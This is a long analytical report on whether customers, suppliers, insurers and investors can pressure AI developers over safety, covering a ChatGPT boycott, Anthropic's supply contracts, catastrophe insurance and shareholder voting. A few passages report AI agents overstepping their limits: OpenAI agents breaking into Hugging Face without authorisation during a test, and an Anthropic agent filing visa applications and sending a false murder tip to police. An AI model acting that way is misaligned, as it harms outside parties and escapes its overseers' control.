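ChatGPT had been losing market share for a year before OpenAI's Pentagon deal. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* cites figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of daily American chatbot users fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026. Over the same period, Fortune (2026) reports, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Digiday gives a slightly different Apptopia series, in which ChatGPT fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, when the series ends. The deal became public in the last two days of that month, so the boycott can have had almost no effect on either series.

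Advertising had also raised Claude's App Store ranking before the dispute came to a head. Anthropic ran commercials during the Super Bowl that mocked OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials aired and entered the top ten on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it stayed there, but Lee reports that it was more than 20 places below the top on February 22. If Lee is right, the Pentagon dispute would have played a larger part in Claude's rise to first place.

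EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, citing an analysis of card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The steepest rise ran from late January through February, so much of it came before OpenAI's deal. TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising* attributes part of the growth to Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and to Claude Cowork, a tool for office work that Anthropic released in January.

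The jump in uninstalls is the figure hardest to explain without users' anger at the deal. Uninstalls increased fourfold overnight when the deal made headlines, and neither a year of slow decline nor a three-week-old advertising campaign would explain such a sudden change. The anger was real, but it accounts for only a small part of what ChatGPT lost and Claude gained that winter.

### Did they stay away?

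ChatGPT had regained first place in the App Store by the time Anthropic's lawsuits were under way in March, and 9to5Mac called the backlash "short-lived". But download rankings are a poor measure of how many people had already left, because someone who deletes an app and never returns affects them only once. Payments are a better measure, and TechCrunch found at the end of March that OpenAI was still adding paid subscribers rapidly.

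YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows the same people for longer. The research firm used emailed receipts from a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on December 31, 2025, to check who was still paying on June 30, 2026.

| Paying for in December | People | Still paying for ChatGPT in June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

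Among those who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, 24.7 percent kept only Claude and 5 percent kept only ChatGPT. That is a clear preference for Claude, but this group made up under 6 percent of the panel. Even if the boycott caused the whole difference in retention, it would amount to about 0.4 percent of all the ChatGPT subscribers studied.

The study can't show how many people left because of the Pentagon. It has no earlier six-month period for comparison, so the 19.6 percent who stopped paying for ChatGPT alone may be ordinary turnover. It also doesn't break down cancellations by month. YipitData warns that it may miss some cancellations and that it found an association, not a cause. The data are consistent with a few committed users leaving for good while nearly everyone else stayed, but also with several other explanations.

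Many of Claude's newcomers seem to have stayed. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in late June that Claude's paying consumers were up roughly 75 percent since January. In March, the same card data had shown a larger increase, a doubling. The two figures may start from different dates, or some of the spring's subscribers may have left.

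### What the boycott changed

On Monday, March 2, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published an amendment. The new wording prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people through commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

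OpenAI's stated purpose was to make its principles as clear as possible. The boycott's organisers credit pressure from the public and from OpenAI's own employees. Lost revenue is unlikely to have been the reason, since three days of cancellations cost the company almost nothing. It may have feared lasting damage to its reputation, or staff resignations. In either case, it responded long before the complaints could have hurt its finances, which suggests that a reputation sanction can influence a developer through the harm it expects, even when few customers leave.

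The change was limited, as OpenAI kept the contract and the amendment covered surveillance but not weapons. The organisers said they would continue until OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and the technology industry's political funds, and until the company refused, in a way outsiders could verify, to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

Nothing on that list concerns how OpenAI tests its models, protects them from theft or decides when to release them. Users acted over military use and party politics, not in response to a safety rating. Meeting every demand would not have made an accident with a future model less likely, and a developer that improved its testing would have gained nothing from these customers.

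Still, the boycott is some evidence against the view that customers ignore harm to outsiders. Few subscribers can have expected autonomous weapons to be aimed at them, although Americans might well have worried about surveillance. They had a vivid story, a single company to blame and a substitute that cost the same. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter quoted by Alberto, argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy in this way. MediaPost's commentary is more doubtful, arguing that most people don't understand what they are buying from an AI company and don't have another one to go to. The second point looks weak for chatbots, since by Alberto's figures one user in five already had more than one installed. The first is more serious, and it would apply more strongly to a dispute about, say, inadequate tests for biological weapons risk than to one about autonomous weapons.

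### What business and public buyers look for

Large organisations buy more at a time than individuals do and can investigate a supplier before signing. Their spending had already moved towards Anthropic, the developer with the best safety ratings. According to Alberto, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent by early 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent.

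Customers may have chosen Anthropic for its reputation for responsibility, which its published research has helped to build, or for the quality of its products. Market shares can't separate these motives, but Anthropic's lead was widest in programming, where it had 54 percent of spending against OpenAI's 21 percent. A company that buys a model to write software can see within a day whether the code works, and probably chooses on that basis. A better test would compare purchases just before and after a developer's safety grade changed while its products stayed much the same. xAI's fall from a D to an F in the Summer 2026 safety index might allow such a test if its large customers published what they spend.

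Public buyers could go further and write a minimum rating into their tenders, as NASA did with safety requirements in its contracts. In the best-documented public purchase of 2026, however, the Pentagon insisted on fewer restrictions. QuitGPT's organisers say one supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. That contract is worth as much as about 4,000 individual subscriptions, so persuading institutions may be a more efficient way to put pressure on a developer. But the petition only asks for a cancellation, and it too grew out of the boycott rather than a rating.

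### After the Hugging Face break-in and the Grok scandal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was much closer than the Pentagon contract to the kind of failure safety researchers worry about, because the agents acted without authorisation. The direct victim was another company, and OpenAI's customers could keep using its products as before.

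OpenAI's revenue gives no clear sign that customers left. The company took in $10 billion between July and September, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Growth then seems to have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

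Nobody has shown that the break-in caused the stall. Businesses often sign year-long contracts, so they might leave months after an incident, but stronger competitors or lower prices would produce the same stall. A figure of $70 billion circulated in September, but sources later explained that it had counted sales through partners in full. The drop to $50 billion therefore reflects a change in accounting and is not evidence that customers left. To find an effect of the break-in, researchers would need to know which customers cancelled, when, and what reasons they gave.

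xAI's experience in January 2026 is a little clearer. That month brought the scandal over the sexual images that people had made with Grok. In the same month Grok reached the highest share of the American chatbot market it had ever had, 15.2 percent, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier, according to the Apptopia figures in Fortune.

A monthly share could hide a loss in the final weeks, and it leaves out advertisers, businesses and users in other countries. Publicity may even have brought in people who wanted to try the feature. But a record month would be surprising if users had left in large numbers. The people harmed were those in the pictures, who were not necessarily Grok's customers, so the result resembles the studies of pollution and money laundering more than it resembles the ChatGPT boycott.

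### When a supplier's models disappear

Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026 that they could lose a product for reasons unrelated to its quality. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order as part of a de facto licensing system. For a business whose software depended on one of those models, losing it for 19 days could matter more than whether a developer's grade was a C or a C+.

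The withdrawal gave buyers a reason to value continuity of supply. The Pentagon had made a similar argument when it warned of models shutting down during an operation. A buyer who puts continuity first may avoid a developer in conflict with the government, even if the conflict is about keeping safety limits. Anthropic's supply was interrupted twice within four months, counting Trump's order to federal agencies.

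The same worry can also make reputation sanctions easier. Customers can guard against a government order by keeping a second supplier ready and building software that works with either company's models. A customer with these preparations in place has already done most of the work needed to leave a careless developer, and could move its business within days.

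## Would chip makers, cloud providers or insurers refuse a poorly rated developer?

A developer that loses its computing supply can't switch as quickly as a customer with a second supplier ready, because training and running its models takes enormous numbers of chips. One refusal from a large supplier could do more damage than thousands of cancelled subscriptions, but the supplier would also lose a great deal.

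Anthropic disclosed the terms of its largest supply contracts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus shows in detail what each side stands to lose, though other developers may have different terms.

### What a refusal would cost the developer

Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts it at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The company rents capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and it spent years building software that divides the work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This limits the damage any one supplier could do.

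Even so, the largest suppliers would be hard to replace at short notice. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, when the last of the rented capacity is due to arrive. Anthropic's entire computing bill averaged about $1.9 billion a month in the second quarter.

Chip makers have less direct control. Anthropic uses many Nvidia chips that belong to SpaceX or a cloud provider, so Nvidia could keep those chips from Anthropic only by persuading their owners to refuse as well. TSMC is even further removed, since it makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A ban that covered all four would leave a developer with almost no other source of chips, but to impose it TSMC would have to tell its biggest customers whom they may serve.

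Anthropic plans to depend less on cloud providers by leasing data centres itself, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, but it would still need chips.

These commitments also make the developer more vulnerable to losing customers. Anthropic owes its suppliers billions, while its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In the second quarter, it had $6 billion left after paying for computing. If it had lost a tenth of its revenue while its computing bill stayed the same, that remainder would have shrunk by 19 percent. A small boycott could therefore reduce profits by about twice the percentage that it reduces sales.

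### What it would cost the supplier

The companies that sell Anthropic computing also finance it, and some own part of it. The minimum purchases in the table come from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other figures come from Zinner and Forlini.

| Supplier | Computing Anthropic has agreed to buy | Money for Anthropic |
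|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | about $10 billion of shares bought in 2026, up to $20 billion more available |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | about $5 billion of shares bought in 2026, up to $15 billion more available |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | owns shares, amount not given |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | not given |
| Broadcom | leases equipment, amount not given | up to $42 billion in loans to cover the rent |

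Anthropic has to pay the three minimums, $276.2 billion in all, even if it uses less capacity. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion is much less certain, because it includes contracts that either side can cancel and purchases that depend on future deliveries.

Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. A cloud provider that cut Anthropic off would probably give it grounds to end the agreement and lose the guaranteed payments, unless the contract lets the provider suspend service over unsafe conduct.

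Amazon's shares in Anthropic may matter even more to Amazon than its sales to the company. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year until April 2036. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent, a stake worth about $116 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's spring funding round. If a refusal cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the owner of a stake that size would lose $11.6 billion, or about a year's minimum payments, on top of the lost business.

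Broadcom's loans give it a similar reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and the interest compounded yearly, it would owe about $65 billion after five years, which would give Broadcom good reason to keep it in business.

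Suppliers attach conditions to their funding, but the reported conditions reward growth. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon provides its $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. A supplier could also tie funding to safety, for example by paying each installment only after an independent audit.

### Musk's "evil detector"

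No chip maker or cloud provider is publicly known to have refused a developer on safety grounds. The closest case is a condition that Elon Musk announced in May 2026, when SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 supercomputer to Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk said he had asked senior Anthropic staff how they ensure that Claude is good for humanity, and that "no one set off my evil detector".

In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and saw the condition as a new supply risk for Anthropic. The condition didn't appear in the formal press release (Fortune, 2026).

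SpaceX may not need such a clause. Under the agreements described in the prospectus, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* observed that the short terms of the original lease let SpaceX take the computing back if it needed more for Grok, its own AI model. If SpaceX cancelled, outsiders could not easily tell whether Musk was worried about safety or wanted the chips. The safety ratings don't explain the condition either, since Anthropic's grade is far above the grade of xAI, Grok's developer.

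The same doubt applies to any supplier that competes with its customer. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI models to app makers while running an app of its own. The company gains by giving its rivals worse service than its own app gets when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the profit from winning users away from rivals, where α is how much an app's quality depends on the supplier's service, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the income the supplier risks losing when rivals leave, where p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival remains a client, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality rivals receive.

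Suppose α = 0.5, m = 2, S = 0.4 and s = 0.2, so the left side is 0.32. If p = 0.5, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the right side is 0.25. The left side is larger, so worse service is worthwhile. If rivals respond twice as strongly to poor service, the right side rises to 0.5 and worse service is no longer worthwhile.

Besanson's model is about access to AI models, but a cloud provider that also develops AI faces a similar choice. It may want to hold back a competing developer regardless of that developer's safety record, although it has less reason to do so if it owns shares in that developer. A refusal on safety grounds would be easier to believe from a supplier such as TSMC, which doesn't sell AI models.

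### Why Google planned to leave Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several competing developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a June 13 Reuters report that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. The report relied on unnamed sources and described a plan, but it shows how quickly a large company may reconsider a business partner.

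In this case, a developer was moving away from its supplier, probably to protect its own secrets. Orders for training data can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model, and a competitor now owned almost half of the company receiving Google's orders. Google could switch to other data suppliers, such as Surge AI or Mercor, without needing a safety rating or agreement with other customers.

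Anthropic has a similar worry about its cloud providers. It warns in its prospectus that they could use what they learn about its business and computing needs to compete with it. Anthropic has nevertheless promised them hundreds of billions of dollars, because it can't easily find that much computing elsewhere. A company may therefore drop a partner that threatens its secrets if it can replace that partner, but not if it depends on it.

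A supplier worried about catastrophic risk has a weaker motive to act than Google had, since most of the harm would fall on strangers. Poor security is an exception because it can harm the supplier directly. A chip designer that shares unreleased designs with a developer could lose them if intruders, or the developer's own AI agents, accessed them without permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a supplier might reasonably ask how well a developer controls its agents.

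### Staff as suppliers of labour

A developer also depends on researchers and engineers, who can leave with knowledge that nobody has written down. In California, where many of them work, employers can't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

OpenAI's employees showed how much power they had over the company in November 2023. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of them threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. They hadn't made better safety practices a condition of staying, so the episode shows that employees can discipline a developer, but not that they will do so over safety.

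Some people do leave over safety. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes a researcher who quit Anthropic, the company with the best safety rating, in September 2026, warning that leading developers were "gambling with our lives". This is only one case, but a developer known for caution may attract the people most likely to resign over danger, so counting such resignations could make a careful company look worse than a careless one.

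The effect on hiring is even harder to measure. A candidate who chooses Anthropic over xAI may care about safety, but may also prefer the pay, shares, colleagues or models. As with purchases, researchers could test for an effect when a developer's safety grade changes, by comparing the share of candidates who accept its offers before and after, if companies published those figures.

Resigning can also make a company less safe, because a worried researcher who leaves can no longer argue against a risky release from the inside and may be replaced by someone less worried. Employees who own shares have a further reason to stay quiet, since a public scandal would make those shares worth less.

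### What makes insurers different

A cloud provider earns as much from a careless developer as from a careful one that rents the same capacity. But an insurer pays when a developer it covers causes a loss, so it has a direct reason to check how careful the developer is. It can charge careless developers more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they improve. A developer that is refused cover could also lose customers, because large businesses rarely buy from developers without general liability and cyber insurance.

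But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the company didn't fund the research.

Trout argues that insurers can add little when accidents are small, frequent and harm customers, because developers already lose business over them. Insurers could do the most about rare disasters that harm outsiders, which customers have the least reason to act on. A developer racing for market share gains little by preventing a disaster that probably won't happen this year, and its founders may be overconfident. Its safety research also helps competitors who didn't pay for it, whereas a single insurer covering several developers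 could fund that research and benefit from all of it.

Evidence from pollution insurance partly supports this argument. Some studies found that companies insured against frequent, minor pollution became less careful or only slightly more careful. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, generally made companies more careful. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million, because one claim could upset their finances for the year.

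Insurers can also protect themselves in ways that protect nobody else. A liability insurer saves money if its client has fewer accidents, but also if the client's lawyers keep damaging documents out of court. Cyber insurers have sometimes relied on lawyers in this way. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability rules, which leave less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

### Exclusions instead of prices

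So far, insurers have mostly declined to cover the largest AI risks. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A cap on each claim limits the remaining coverage.

Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to their policies. In November 2025, a trade publication reported that Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Insurers fear "silent AI", meaning AI losses that they might have to pay under older policies that don't mention AI. They faced similar unexpected claims from cyberattacks in the 2010s.

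This kind of exclusion applies regardless of the developer's record, so it isn't a reputation sanction. If no insurer will cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, a developer with excellent safeguards can't get cover for one either, and no developer can earn a lower premium for that risk by improving its safeguards.

Some insurers, including Munich Re, Chubb and several new specialist companies, offer cover for AI products. Their policies could reward reliable products, but so far cover only small and medium accidents.

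*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that its insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses without limit. The cost of insuring its directors and executives is rising, but companies preparing to go public often pay more for this insurance, so the increase doesn't show that insurers are charging Anthropic more because of its safety record.

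### Losses too large to pay

Anthropic also warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, or for "the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout estimates that one company can buy at most roughly $20 billion of coverage, based on adding up the largest policies that insurers write for businesses such as airlines and nuclear plants.

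A developer may have too little money to compensate the victims of a disaster it causes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and it has less reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it owns. Insurance partly corrects this by turning a possible future loss into a premium the company has to pay now.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and a precaution would halve that chance. The table shows what the precaution would be worth per year, assuming the premium equals the insurer's expected payments and the insurer pays before the developer does.

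| Harm from the disaster | Worth to the public | Worth to the developer without insurance | Worth to the developer with $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $5 million | $15 million |

Insurance gives the developer the right incentive to guard against a $20 billion disaster. It triples the incentive to guard against a $1 trillion disaster, but the developer still has no financial reason to spend more than $15 million on a precaution worth $500 million to the public. Insurance can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on the policy.

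Trout concluded that a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt the largest technology companies but might bankrupt some startups. That analysis used finances from 2025 or earlier, when Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion a year. Anthropic now takes in more than $2 billion a month, so it could probably raise the money more easily. But it also owes its suppliers far more.

### Making developers buy insurance

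Trout thinks the market won't produce useful catastrophe insurance on its own, because overconfident developers buy too little and insurers prefer not to offer it. The article proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members of the mutual would share the cost of each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to demand better safeguards from one another. The rule would forbid a developer from setting up its own insurer to cover only itself, since that insurer would have no independent reason to be strict.

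The main objection is that nobody knows how to price disasters that have never happened. In Trout's own case studies, insurers priced nuclear accidents reasonably well because they knew what to look for, but the September 11, 2001 terrorist attacks and the COVID-19 business closures surprised them. An insurer might likewise study the AI dangers experts already discuss and miss a new one. Insurers also find it harder to prevent deliberate crimes than accidents, so they would probably do less about a terrorist using a model to build a weapon than about an AI agent escaping control.

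An insurer cares about harm to strangers only if the law makes its client pay for that harm. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing support for making AI developers pay for the harm they cause even when nobody can prove negligence. Support grew as more reports emerged of AI agents acting without permission. One of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in American visa applications and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Neither action had much effect, and Anthropic seems to have discovered them only months later, while searching its records. Even under strict liability, an insurer would need records like these to work out which developer to charge more.

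## Can investors make unsafe AI development more expensive?

Leading AI developers regularly need new money from investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 and $91.6 billion more when it listed its shares in November. An investor who thinks a developer is unsafe can put pressure on it by selling its shares or refusing to buy them, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit". The investor can also keep the shares and demand changes, usually by voting at shareholder meetings, which Hirschman called "voice".

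### How refusing shares raises a firm's costs

Selling a share takes no money from the firm, because another investor pays for it. The sale can hurt the firm only by lowering its share price. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modeled how this might happen to polluters. If some investors refuse a polluter's shares, the others have to hold more of them and bear more of the risk, which they will do only at a lower price that gives them a higher expected return. That return is the firm's cost of capital, because the firm has to offer the same terms when it next sells shares.

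A polluter in this model cleans up once its extra cost of capital exceeds the cost of cleaning up. With realistic numbers, no firm cleaned up until more than 20 percent of investors refused polluters' shares. At the time, such investors controlled at most 10 percent of funds.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) are much more pessimistic, estimating in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that divestment at current levels raises the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. Large portfolios of "clean" and "dirty" shares also rise and fall almost together, so other investors need only a tiny discount to swap clean shares for dirty ones.

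In a standard model with these ingredients, the increase in the cost of capital is

k × g / (1 − g)

where g is the share of money that refuses the firm and k depends on how risky the shares are, how many firms the investors avoid, and how easily other shares can replace them. With g at 2 percent, an increase of 0.44 basis points implies a k of about 21.6. The table applies that figure to the $91.6 billion Anthropic raised in November.

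| Share of money refusing | Increase in cost of capital (basis points) | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 | $4 million |
| 10% | 2.4 | $22 million |
| 20% | 5.4 | $49 million |
| 50% | 21.6 | $197 million |
| 80% | 86 | $790 million |

If 2 percent of the money stayed away, the extra $4 million would pay for about an hour and a half of Anthropic's computing. Better testing that cost $50 million a year and brought back all the objecting investors would pay for itself only if at least about 20 percent of the money had been staying away. For a precaution costing $500 million a year, the minimum would be about 72 percent.

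These numbers are rough, because k comes from a broad group of companies. A single AI developer has fewer close substitutes, which would raise k, but is also a smaller part of what investors own, which would lower it.

The calculation also counts only new money. Managers who care about the value of all the existing shares have more to lose. If profits are constant, raising a 10 percent cost of capital by 0.44 basis points would cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by about $660 million. That is more than the testing programme's present-value cost of $500 million, so a cheap precaution could in principle pay for itself even now. But the loss would be less than four cents on an $83 share, which managers would not notice when Anthropic's shares fell by more than $14 between the opening and the close of their first day.

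### How good is the evidence on divestment?

Berk and van Binsbergen tested their prediction on an index of socially responsible American companies that a large Vanguard fund tracks. When a company joined or left the index, its share price barely moved. An older study, cited in *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), found that apartheid-era divestment had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

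Other researchers have found larger effects. An early version of *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2023) cites a study of what managers told investors on earnings calls. Managers of polluting firms thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean firms between 2016 and 2021. That is almost 600 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Some of the gap may reflect worries about climate regulation, and managers may be wrong about what investors are doing. But managers act on the cost they believe they face, so even a mistaken belief could change what a company does.

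The type of finance probably matters too. According to a review that Broccardo and colleagues cite, exit has little lasting effect on the prices of publicly traded shares but can affect the valuations of other kinds of assets. AI developers rely heavily on private funding rounds and loans, which involve fewer investors, and each can negotiate its own terms.

An investor's refusal to fund an AI developer changes little if someone else will provide the money. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that a profitable project rarely goes unfunded because one investor declines, and that investors do more good by paying for useful projects that would otherwise lose money. For AI, that might mean funding safety research that a developer couldn't justify commercially, rather than refusing to fund its next model.

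### Could dearer capital make a developer more careless?

Even if exit raised a firm's cost of capital as intended, the firm might respond by becoming more harmful. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that polluting firms emitted substantially more greenhouse gas relative to revenue when capital became more expensive, while clean firms hardly changed their emissions when it became cheaper.

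Their example compares the insurer Travelers with Martin Marietta, which makes cement and other building materials. Martin Marietta emits about 1,000 times as much carbon per dollar of revenue, so cutting Travelers' emissions to zero would equal a cut of 0.1 percent at Martin Marietta. An investor who moves money from Martin Marietta to Travelers is rewarding a company that has almost no emissions to cut. Martin Marietta, in turn, may put off investing in cleaner production, which costs money now and pays off years later.

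The same could happen with AI safety. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on security today to prevent a theft that would cost it $150 million five years from now. At an 8 percent cost of capital, avoiding that loss is worth $102 million today, so the developer goes ahead. At 10 percent it is worth only $93 million, so the developer drops the plan and releases its next product sooner.

The comparison with pollution has limits. Unlike an insurer with no pollution to clean up, the developers with the best safety ratings build some of the most capable models, so cheaper capital could either increase or reduce the harm they do. A developer short of money might also train smaller models. Hartzmark and Shue (2024) distinguish making firms cleaner from making dirty industries smaller, and their finding is mainly evidence against using divestment to make firms cleaner. They also acknowledge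 that other effects could outweigh the one they found. Someone who wants AI development to slow down could still favour making capital more expensive, provided the money doesn't go to a less careful rival instead.

### When voting beats selling

Broccardo and colleagues compare exit and voice in a model where a firm can pay a cost d to prevent harm h to people all over the world. Preventing the harm is worthwhile for society if h is greater than d. Investors place some weight λ on other people's welfare, from 0 for someone completely selfish to 1 for someone who values a stranger's dollar as much as their own. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the firm votes to prevent the harm if

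s × d < λ × (h − d)

Suppose a precaution would cost an AI developer $1 billion and prevent an expected $3 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns one millionth of the company would lose $1,000. If she values a stranger's dollar at only a hundredth of a cent, the $2 billion net benefit to society is worth $200,000 to her, so she votes for the precaution. Almost any concern for others is enough, because the vote makes every shareholder pay and each pays very little. If most shareholders care even slightly, the vote produces the best result for society.

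The same woman has much less reason to sell. Selling one millionth of the shares will almost certainly not change what the developer does, and she would give up an investment she wanted. In the model, nobody sells unless the most concerned investors care enough to pay most of the $1 billion themselves. Exit can also push firms into precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

Exit is the better strategy if most shareholders are completely selfish, since they would vote against any precaution that costs them money. Exit also attracts more attention, because the press covers a shareholder vote once or twice but can report on a boycott or divestment campaign every time someone famous joins. Broccardo and colleagues cite research finding that boycotts succeed mainly by damaging a company's reputation in the media, not by reducing demand. OpenAI's quick amendment of its Pentagon contract,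 before cancellations could have hurt its revenue, fits that pattern.

Voice has an advantage over customer pressure in addressing catastrophic risk, because the shareholder in the model counts harm to strangers. A shareholder who owns shares in several AI developers can also vote for the same precaution at all of them, so that none falls behind the others by complying. But the model assumes everyone knows how large the harm is, while actual shareholders disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe and get most of their information from the company. Brundage and colleagues list investors among the groups that need a reliable way to check whether promised safeguards exist.

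The vote in the model is also binding, whereas most American shareholder proposals are advisory, and until recently few passed. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2020 and 20 percent in the first half of 2021, before the political backlash against this kind of investing. There is some evidence that proposals influence companies, including a study cited by Broccardo and colleagues which found that firms reduced toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental activists targeted them with proposals.

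### Who holds the votes at AI developers

Outside shareholders can't win a vote if one person holds a majority of the votes. Broccardo and colleagues give Mark Zuckerberg's control of Facebook, now Meta, as an example. An AI safety proposal at Meta can't pass without his support, even if every other shareholder votes for it. Alphabet's founders also hold shares with ten votes each. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so outside investors have a better chance of winning a vote there. But both companies depend on other developers for many of the models they sell, so a vote about their own practices would address only part of the risk. OpenAI is still private, so the public has no votes in it.

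Anthropic's public shareholders have very little power either. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the structure in the company's October filing. There are five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They could therefore defeat a proposal for independent safety audits even if every other shareholder voted for it.

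This control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. Amodei owned only about 2 percent in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which they can do without losing the vote. They lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

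Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect shareholders to press for costly changes may protect themselves in advance with unequal voting rights. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports a similar motive, citing two people who said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside pressure.

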